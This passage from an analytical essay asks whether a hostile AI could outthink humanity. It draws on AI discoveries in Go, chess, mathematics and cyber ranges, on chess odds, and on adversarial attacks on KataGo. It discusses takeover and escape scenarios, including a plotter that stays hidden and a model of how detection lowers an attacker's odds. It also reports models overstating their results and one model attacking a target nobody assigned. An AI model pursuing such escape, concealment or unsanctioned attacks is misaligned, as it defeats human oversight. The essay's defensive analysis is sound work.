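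Deutsch distinguishes calculating from understanding, and he describes his own mental arithmetic as "mindless". He says that universality in explaining "rests on" universality in computing. The AlphaFold example shows that it can't rest on that alone, because a person could carry out every step of a calculation without ever finding the explanation.

Limited working memory may also put some strategies beyond human understanding. Writing things down helps when the parts of an explanation make sense separately, like the chapters of a long book. But suppose a plan works because of how five hundred facts affect one another. Those facts form 124,750 pairs, and many more larger combinations. A reader could look up any pair but can hold only four or five things in mind at once, so they might never see why the whole plan works. A mind with much more working memory might see it immediately. Although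 the two minds differ only in how much memory they have, this looks like a difference in the kind of thing they can understand.

Deutsch's answer, a good one, is that people can condense ideas. He points out in Naval's interview that Darwin needed a whole book to explain natural selection, but once people had the concept, they could state his solution in a paragraph. That single idea explained an enormous number of facts about living things. Perhaps somebody could find an idea that explains the five hundred facts in the same way.

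Not everything can be shortened, though. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of a thousand zeros and ones. If we also write descriptions in zeros and ones, fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ of them are shorter than 990 digits. So fewer than one sequence in a thousand can have a description that short, and nobody, however clever, can shorten the rest by more than ten digits.

The reason a plan works is unlikely to be as patternless as a random sequence, and scientists have often found simple ideas behind complicated facts. But some plans might work for reasons too long for a person to hold in mind. People could still check such a plan piece by piece. They would not understand it by Fortune's test, but they would by a looser test that requires only following each step. Hardly any plan would be incomprehensible by the looser test.

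### Vinge's fast dog

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, contrasted a faster mind with a better one. He called the faster one "weak superhumanity" and thought even that would be hard to control. He imagined a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free.

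"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-like mind. Vinge found it hard to say exactly what it would be like, so he suggested imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He evidently thought that a thousand years of a dog's life would not add up to any human insight, but he added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

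Deutsch would probably agree about the dog. He told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets out, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get free. A faster dog would only shake itself faster. He and Vinge disagree about whether anything could surpass people as people surpass dogs. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to merge, copy parts of themselves and share thoughts far faster than speech allows, and he complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind. Deutsch thinks people already have the rewiring that matters. To him, an AI that thinks very fast is just a mind with a fast computer, and a human can have a fast computer too.

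*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's distinction between a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, and its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first building a better mind. Bostrom gives all three kinds of superintelligence the same indirect reach, and he includes present-day humanity too, if people can build a superintelligence at all. So he almost agrees with Deutsch about what people could eventually reach.

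But Bostrom expects direct reach to differ. He thinks a mind of higher quality could probably solve some problems that no number of ordinary people could, no matter how well they worked together. The parts of these problems would depend on each other so heavily that nobody could solve or check them one at a time. He suggests that some strategic thinking may be like this.

Much of what Deutsch says about adding hardware to brains concerns indirect reach. In a conflict, people would have to respond with the brains, computers and knowledge they already had. Better minds would help only if people could build them in time and trust them.

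### A plan that takes 10,000 person-years to follow

Suppose a hostile AI has a plan that would take 10,000 person-years to follow. A trained person could check any step, so the plan is understandable in principle. If historians were still able to work after the plan succeeded, two hundred of them could understand all of it in fifty years.

To do 10,000 person-years of reading in the week they have, the defenders would need about 520,000 trained readers and a way to divide the plan perfectly among them. But later steps usually build on earlier ones. Even if only one ten-thousandth of the plan had to be read in order, that part would take a year. Each reader would also know only a tiny part of the plan, so somebody would still have to put the parts together.

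AI tools could help a great deal. A thousand readers would get through about 19 person-years of material in a week, so to finish in that time they would need tools that made them roughly 520 times faster. That may be possible, but they would then have to accept nearly everything the tools produced without checking it.

A million copies of an AI, each working at human speed, could do 10,000 person-years of work in under four days. A plan they produced could take people far less time to understand, because finding an idea usually takes much longer than learning it. Students learn in a year or two the calculus that mathematicians took generations to develop. Some of AI's results are harder to understand. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, an attempt at a readable version of AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed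 250,000 pages. Someone who read ten pages every working day would need about a century to finish it. That is only a hundredth of the 10,000 person-years, but an AI that wanted to confuse its readers could presumably make its work even harder to follow.

The example makes the defenders' task easier by giving them a copy of the plan. Real defenders would have to work it out from what they saw happening. But they might be able to stop the plan without understanding most of it if they recognised one essential step. So the 10,000 person-years matter most when every step looks harmless on its own.

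### What is left if Deutsch is right

If Deutsch's whole argument succeeds, no strategy is beyond human understanding. That would help defenders who survived a first defeat. A person who loses to a chess engine can study the game and avoid the same trap next time, whereas a chimpanzee could never learn how most human technology works, however often people used it against him. But a takeover is by definition lasting, so people might never get to use what they had learned.

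The argument doesn't rule out strategies that humans would fail to predict or recognise. The householder of the 11th century was a universal explainer too, if anyone is, and still would not have recognised the drawing of an air conditioner. In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch similarly says that people in 1900, asked what knowledge would be needed to make plenty of electricity in 2000, would not have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. He adds that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crossword puzzles. He was arguing that a creative mind can't know in advance which knowledge will solve its problem. For the same reason, its opponents can't know which knowledge it will use against them.

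Even if people can eventually understand anything, they may also understand very little for a very long time. Deutsch believes that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals could already create explanations, because they could not have made their tools otherwise. By his account, people and their relatives then made hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years.

If McGinn is right instead, and people can't understand some ideas, those ideas still might not help an AI win. The AI would have to find a strategy among them that worked better than hacking or bribery. Those who expect a superintelligence to win by strategies no human would think of can accept everything Deutsch says. They would have to drop the comparison with chimpanzees but could keep the one with the 11th century.

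## What AI has found that people had missed: games, mathematics and hacking

No philosopher has produced a strategy that people could never understand, but computers have found many things that people had missed. Most of these finds are less strange than the headlines suggest. A program that plays a brilliant move or proves a famous theorem may be using a known method better than people do, or combining known ideas in a way nobody had tried. A find would match the air conditioner only if experts would have rejected it even with the drawing in front of them.

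### Games and a strange circuit

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than good players would normally go in that position. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Based on records of human games, AlphaGo estimated that a person would play there about one time in ten thousand. It won that game, and won the match by four games to one.

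Professionals who reviewed the game could see the purpose of move 37, though they had not predicted it. Lee played a similarly unexpected move, move 78, in the fourth game, which he won. AlphaGo had put the chance of each move at about one in ten thousand. Amateurs have since beaten much stronger Go programs. People have also learned from AI. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. They found that professionals made significantly better decisions and tried more new moves once superhuman programs appeared.

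Chess provides a more direct test of whether people can learn a machine's ideas. AlphaZero taught itself to play, with no human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for patterns of activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, then discarded any that a second program couldn't learn from examples and any that was as typical of human games as of AlphaZero's.

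Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. Because all four studied the solutions, the experiment can't separate the effect of studying them from the effect of practice. The result also can't show whether AlphaZero used concepts too complicated to teach, because Schut and colleagues' filtering would have removed them along with the noise.

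The strangest find came from a search with no intelligence behind it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He let a computer rewire 100 cells on a chip, with no clock to time the circuit. The computer tried random designs on the chip itself, kept the best and made altered copies. After several thousand rounds it had a working circuit. Most engineers would have called the job hopeless, because the cells react within billionths of a second and the tones vary about a hundred thousand times more slowly.

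A few of the cells had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They evidently influenced their neighbours through some physical effect that a wiring diagram doesn't show. An engineer with the complete diagram would not have expected the circuit to work, so it's a fair example of the unrecognisable grade. Thompson and his colleagues later explained most of what it did, but not all. The design also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. The search had found it only by testing thousands of designs on a physical chip.

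### Old tools and short proofs

The finds in mathematics are harder to dismiss, because very able people had been looking for the same results for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and found that 32 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

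Counterexamples seem to be a minority of AI's mathematical results, although one might expect them to be easier for a machine to find than proofs. A machine can refute a claim about every number or shape by trying candidates until it finds one exception, whereas a proof has to give a reason that covers every case. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, against a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released on a single day in October were counterexamples, almost the same share as djbinder found for AI.

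Even finding a counterexample can take more than patience. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat sheet. He proposed an upper limit, which mathematicians believed for eighty years. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. Park (2026) explains in *Automation Without Understanding* that the model used tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had spent a century developing for entirely different purposes. There were already experts in those tools and experts on Erdős's question, but nobody had successfully combined the two. As with a good chess move, people had not predicted the argument but could follow it once it was found. Nine mathematicians were able to check it and rewrite it for other people.

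A language model solved another of Erdős's problems, which had been open for 60 years, in less than a page. According to Physics World, people had always started from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability, and the model took a different route. The Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman compared the result to a proof from "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God keeping the most elegant arguments. An expert could appreciate the proof within minutes, yet many people had looked for one without finding it. That should worry anyone who trusts that people would have noticed a simple route to some goal if one existed.

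On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, such as every house on a power grid. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. In a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

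Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran came close to this result in 2002. They published a method and proved that none could be faster, but they couldn't say how fast it was. So people can have a tool for decades without knowing how good it is.

The new records for elliptic curves involved less novelty. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich it is in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches made better use of a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so he could understand it without an explanation.

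### The Riemann hypothesis

The best candidate for an unrecognisable find by a modern AI is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

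*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lays out the argument in three steps:

1. The proof constructs certain weighted counts of the primes up to a number *x*. It shows that, over long stretches of numbers as far out as you like, these counts stay below a ceiling that grows barely faster than the square root of *x*.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the counts through that ceiling, so there are no zeros there.
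3. The function has a mirror symmetry about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Mathematicians already understood the second and third steps well. The hard part is establishing the ceiling, which the proof does with a chain of "theta lifts", a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. The chain is about as long as the square root of *x*, so it has roughly a thousand lifts for numbers around a million, and roughly a million for numbers around a trillion.

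Human mathematicians developed most of the ideas the claimed proof uses. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites press coverage in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Alpöge also guided the work, starting from an analogy with an older proof of a related statement and pointing Claude towards a setting where it might apply. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed an expert's guidance. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

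Experts who read Alpöge's outline could not make sense of it. One told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a fairly small program can check every step. The experts had seen the plan and would not have expected it to work, so it nearly fits the definition of an unrecognisable strategy. But the outline was only four pages long, and Alpöge wrote it before he had mastered parts of the argument himself, so a better-written account might have convinced them sooner.

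Volunteers could check the proof without being convinced by its ideas, because Alpöge had released about 17 million lines of Lean code. They checked that the code compiled without errors and that it stated and proved the right theorem, and they ran the proof through several independently written checkers. The next day they declared full confidence in it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hardly anybody could explain at the time why the proof worked.

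The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that reasoning people can't follow is not a proof in the full sense, because a proof should give people insight. That may be the right standard for mathematics, but in a conflict a plan can work even if nobody understands why.

The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof was mathematics' "Move 37 moment". The comparison understates how odd the proof looked. Go professionals came to understand move 37 by playing on for a while, whereas number theorists at first had to trust a computer that the Riemann proof was correct. An earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis is closer to move 37. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to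 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians could state that argument concisely in a note for experts.

### Breaking into computers

Hacking is closer to a struggle for power than number theory is, and a hostile AI would have obvious uses for it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run that finished (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

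The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. In many hacking exercises, the designers hide a flaw and see whether the model finds it, so success shows only that the model can find a route that someone else prepared. Here the models did original security research and found a way through that the designers had not prepared. Breaking into a company's computers is a familiar plan, though its details here were not predicted. José Luis Ricón expects roughly this combination from a hostile AI in general.

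The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them more initial access than the institute intended. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Still, AI models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

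Much of the world's software probably has flaws that people have missed. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would have let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain more control of it. Linux's code is public, and thousands of programmers have worked on it since the 1990s. This kind of flaw has long been known in computer security, but a thousand undiscovered examples may be worth more to an attacker than a single flaw of a new kind.

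### A method the models missed

AI has also failed to find things that people found. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI took a better method for training AI models that researchers had recently developed, and asked two models that had not seen it to invent something as good. The models spent thousands of dollars on their own experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method brings, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

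The task should have suited the models, because experiments in AI research give quick results. Fast feedback alone therefore doesn't guarantee discoveries. The models' reports also overstated what they had achieved. In mathematics, a Lean kernel would have rejected an exaggerated claim at once, but experimental results can be interpreted too favorably. An AI planning something as vague as gaining influence over a government could fool itself even more easily.

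This failure may not last long. GPT-5.6 Sol had also never beaten the UK institute's hardest network, but its successors beat that network every time. Epoch tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task. But they already knew about the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether AI could invent one. To repeat the test properly, Epoch would need a good new method that no model has read about, which depends on people continuing to make discoveries before AI does.

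### How long people took to understand

None of these finds is incomprehensible, as far as anyone can tell. They differ greatly in how long it took people to catch up.

| Find | Closest grade | How long people took to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve records | Known method | No time, since the technique was human |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Unpredicted | Hours, for professionals |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Unpredicted | A course of puzzles, for grandmasters |
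| Erdős's 60-year-old problem | Unpredicted | About as long as it takes to read a page |
| Unit distance counterexample | Unpredicted | By the day of the announcement, for nine experts |
| Minimum spanning trees | Unpredicted | By the time the authors posted it |
| Thompson's circuit | Unrecognisable | Years, and then not completely |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Unrecognisable at first | More than two weeks so far |

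Understanding a machine's argument sometimes leads quickly to new results. The Decoder reports that people adapted the core technique of the unit distance result within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. Park argues that such follow-up work depends on a community with years of training, because experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's argument before others could build on it. People without that training would have had a correct answer they couldn't use.

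The Riemann proof is taking longer, though not as long as the first reports implied. The 250,000-page version that Romero and others described was a joke, as Alpöge admitted a few days later. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. At ten pages every working day, that would take about 24 years to read, compared with a century for 250,000 pages.

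Nobody will have to read all of the original proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original length. The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed all its checks. David Deutsch could fairly cite it as an example of people condensing ideas, although an AI did much of the condensing.

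The proof has been shortened, but mathematicians are still working to understand it. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein also wrote a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by November 22. It reduces the theorem to thirteen assumptions and doesn't fully prove any of them. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but left out the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

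The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that understanding a result means making it fit in your brain, and he thinks nobody has done that yet. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," he says (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is cheerful about the same fact, and ends his post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) with "Now the work on RH can begin." He writes that people used to get a proof only when its author understood it, but that proof and understanding are now separate.

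In all these cases, the people and companies involved wanted others to understand the results. OpenAI's result was published with a paper by nine experts who had evidently seen it beforehand. Anthropic's staff helped shorten the Riemann proof. Schut and colleagues picked out the most teachable parts of what AlphaZero had learned. A hostile AI would offer no such help, so the table shows something like a best case for human understanding.

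Defenders need to take a plan seriously to stop it, though they may not need to understand all of it. People are likely to dismiss a plan that looks odd, as the experts were ready to dismiss Alpöge's outline.

### What carries over to a struggle for power

Games, mathematics and hacking exercises differ from a struggle for power in that people choose the problems and a machine can quickly check the results.

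Failure matters less when results can be checked quickly. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried, so it failed on more than nine in ten. Leech and colleagues estimate that each published result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. The failures harmed nobody, and nobody tried to stop the next attempt. But a plotter with the same success rate would give itself away through some of its failures.

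A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure exposes the plotter with probability *c*. The plotter keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught. Its chance of succeeding first is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*).

With OpenAI's figures, *s* is about 0.093. If one failure in a hundred leads to exposure, the plotter has a 91% chance of succeeding first. If one in ten does, the chance is about even, and if one in two does, it is 17%. The model assumes that attempts are independent and that success is worth as much whenever it comes, which is too simple for any real plot. But it suggests that a defender who can't foresee any particular attack could still greatly reduce the plotter's chances by making failed attacks easier to notice.

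Mathematicians can also check whether they have succeeded. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a correct theorem stays correct. An AI that had bribed an official could not confirm in the same way that the bribe had worked. The official might be lying, might lose their job the following week or might have told the police. Somebody trying to hold power needs a plan that keeps working while other people respond to it, and no proof checker can verify that in advance.

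People also chose the problems in these cases. They gave OpenAI's model its 4,000 questions, each already stated precisely, and most had been important to mathematicians for years. Alpöge decided that his analogy was worth pursuing. The UK institute told its models which network to attack. An AI seeking power would have to decide for itself which of countless possible steps were worth taking, and there is much less evidence of AI doing this well. In the institute's July exercise, Mythos 5 did choose a target that nobody had assigned, the maintainer of a real software project, but that attack failed.

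Discovering something also doesn't necessarily bring power. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results that OpenAI released in October. He had no doubt that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas could do many new things with them, some of them useful. He added that people could instead let AI understand and apply the ideas for them. In that case, an AI might use an idea for some time before anyone else saw how it could be useful.

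AI's success in games and mathematics carries over best to hacking, because an attacker usually knows straight away whether it has gained access and can often practise on its own copy of the software, where failures reveal nothing to the target. An AI would be most likely to surprise people in the parts of a takeover that resemble this, such as getting hold of computing power or stealing money held online. It would be least likely to do so in alliances and wars, which offer few chances to practise and in which the other side changes its behaviour after each attempt.

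The mathematical results undermine the common reassurance that people would already have thought of any really effective plan for defeating humanity. Mathematicians are clever, share what they find, and can test ideas without risk, yet they missed a proof shorter than a page for 60 years. Far fewer people have spent their careers looking for ways to defeat humanity, and those who have looked could not try out their ideas. Human knowledge of that subject probably has bigger gaps, even if an AI would find it harder to tell which of its ideas would work.

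## How far skill makes up for weaker resources: chess odds, persuasion and forecasting

Even with a good plan, a hostile AI would start without land, factories or soldiers, and probably on somebody else's computers. Chess players have long measured how large a disadvantage better thinking can overcome by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or the queen.

The results are easiest to read as Elo ratings, which turn a difference in strength into an expected score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. International masters are usually rated around 2400, grandmasters 2500 or more, and the world's best players above 2700.

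### What an extra queen seemed to be worth

Sceptics used to cite odds chess with some confidence. The forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. By that arithmetic, AlphaZero without its queen would play like someone rated 1500, and any grandmaster would reliably beat it.

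In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. With a rating of about 1100 against the engine's 3549, titotal had less than one chance in a million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Removing both bishops made the contest roughly equal. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one.

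The winning method was to avoid big mistakes and swap pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, where a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, titotal began with 39 points against the engine's 30. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18. That is a proportionally bigger advantage, and the engine had fewer pieces left to set traps with. From this, titotal concludes that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a superhuman player.

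### An engine trained to play from behind

Both of these arguments relied on engines designed for even games. Such an engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. When it starts without its queen, it rates nearly every line of play as lost, so it has little basis for choosing the one in which a person would probably make a mistake.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent. A program using ordinary search won 23% of its games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% when it examined 800. At 20,000 positions it won only 25%, because the extra search made it play more like an engine in an even game. Joshi then changed the search so that examining more positions still improved the program's own moves, but the replies it predicted stayed as weak as those from a short search. With that change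 it won 37%, 58% and 82% at the same three settings.

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, put this search into a set of "odds bots" that anyone can play online. They had also trained the bots on games against programs that imitate human players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each version needed between 100,000 and 500,000 such games. The table gives some of the bots' results, with each player's starting time followed by the seconds added per move.

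| Leela starts without | Time for the human | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 17 club players and masters, average 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
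| A queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew the match |

The Nakamura results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, had expected the missing rook to matter more than it did.

The 90-minute games are the most careful test. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the players met at a club, the organisers ruled out cheating, and wins and draws earned prize money. Leela still moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a single home computer. Nobody who scored below 97% on a standard measure of accuracy beat it, and some people who scored 90 to 92% lost.

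### Why the opponent's strength and the clock matter

Starting a chess game a knight ahead helps a skilled player far more than an unskilled one, because it takes skill to keep the extra piece and use it. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, puts the knight's value at about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level, perhaps 600 when that player is rated 1800, and only about 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident within a few moves anyway.

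Thinking time also makes a large difference. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in three-minute games but 2321 in 90-minute games. That gap is nearly 600 points, and a player rated 600 points below an opponent should score about 3% against them. With more time for the humans, a program that had beaten the world's elite was a fair match for a good master. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in the slow games a player rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela when it starts without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would do so when it starts without a knight.

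Even one extra second per move helps human players against a chess bot. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to finish ahead of a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. In three-minute games with no added time, titled players scored so badly that Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, which lowered the bot's rating by more than a hundred points. Beating the bot took over 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave a player about 40% more time. Only Xiong won the prize. The next best player lost 32–25, and no other grandmaster came close to an even score.

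The sceptics' claim about the queen has therefore proved wrong for fast games, but it probably still holds for slow ones. Kaufman, who is 78, says that at queen odds he usually loses in blitz but usually wins when he has longer to think.

A conflict with an AI would also have fast and slow parts. Breaking into a computer network can take minutes, while building a factory gives everyone months to notice and respond. The chess results suggest that people with more resources gain a lot from slowing a contest down, but only the humans got extra time in these games, because Leela moved quickly throughout. An AI in a slow conflict would use the extra time too, unless its opponents could limit its computing power.

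### What chess leaves out

Some of the online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post with graphs of many such games, suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder challenge, while people who keep losing carry on. Players also tend to copy the program's fast pace. These biases don't affect the games in Jerusalem.

Chess odds are also small compared with the imbalance a new AI might face. An extra queen gives one side 30% more material, but humanity could have thousands of times the resources of an AI that had just escaped. With a large enough handicap, Leela loses to almost anyone. A commenter on the forum post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it played without bishops or knights.

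Other differences favour the AI. As titotal points out, real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal. Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, as the Tlaxcalans did when they joined Cortés against the Aztecs. Chess players can also see the whole board and know from the first move that they are in a contest. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would stay hidden until it was sure of winning, so people would never get to use their greater resources.

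A draw could also be worth more in a real conflict than it was in the $300 challenge. Players found draws fairly easy to get, since Leela would usually repeat moves while it was far behind. Draws didn't help them win the prize, but people facing a hostile AI might gladly accept a stalemate that left them in control.

### The hole in superhuman Go

Leela wins by exploiting the mistakes people tend to make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used the same approach against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an attacking program that repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. After training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten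 million positions per move.

The attacker was bad at Go, and Tony Wang, a novice, beat it comfortably. Its only strategy was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. According to *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, he beat the strongest program then available on a popular Go server in 14 games out of 15, without computer help during play. Exploiting this one flaw let him beat the more skilled program even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a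 top professional would practically never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer soon had a small share of its training games start from positions of this kind. The original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program with a slightly different version of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair, and newly trained attackers beat each of them:

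- **Practice on known examples.** The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on many more ring positions. A new attacker beat it in 56% of games, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time at a lower setting, using an unrelated blunder.
- **An arms race.** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A fresh one, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% when the defender searched less but only 4% when it searched 4,096 positions.
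- **A different design.** They built a new Go program around another type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

The repairs made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. In a comment under the forum post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings of stones are rare when the program plays against itself, so it never gets enough training on them. There are a huge number of possible ring positions, and what it learns about some doesn't carry over well to others. It therefore still misjudges many, including some that humans consider simple.

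A system that is superhuman on average can therefore still make mistakes that no competent person would make, particularly in situations it has rarely met. A takeover would involve many such situations. But Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, so people would have trouble finding a similar flaw in a hostile AI without a copy of it. The company that trained the AI would have one, and could look for flaws before anything went wrong. People facing an escaped AI that had since changed itself might not have a copy of the current version.

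An AI could also look for weaknesses in people. Today's chatbots talk with hundreds of millions of people, which gives an AI many chances to find rare situations that people handle badly. People might feel safe when they aren't, just as KataGo rated losing positions as safe, and fixing one weakness might leave many similar ones.

### Changing people's minds

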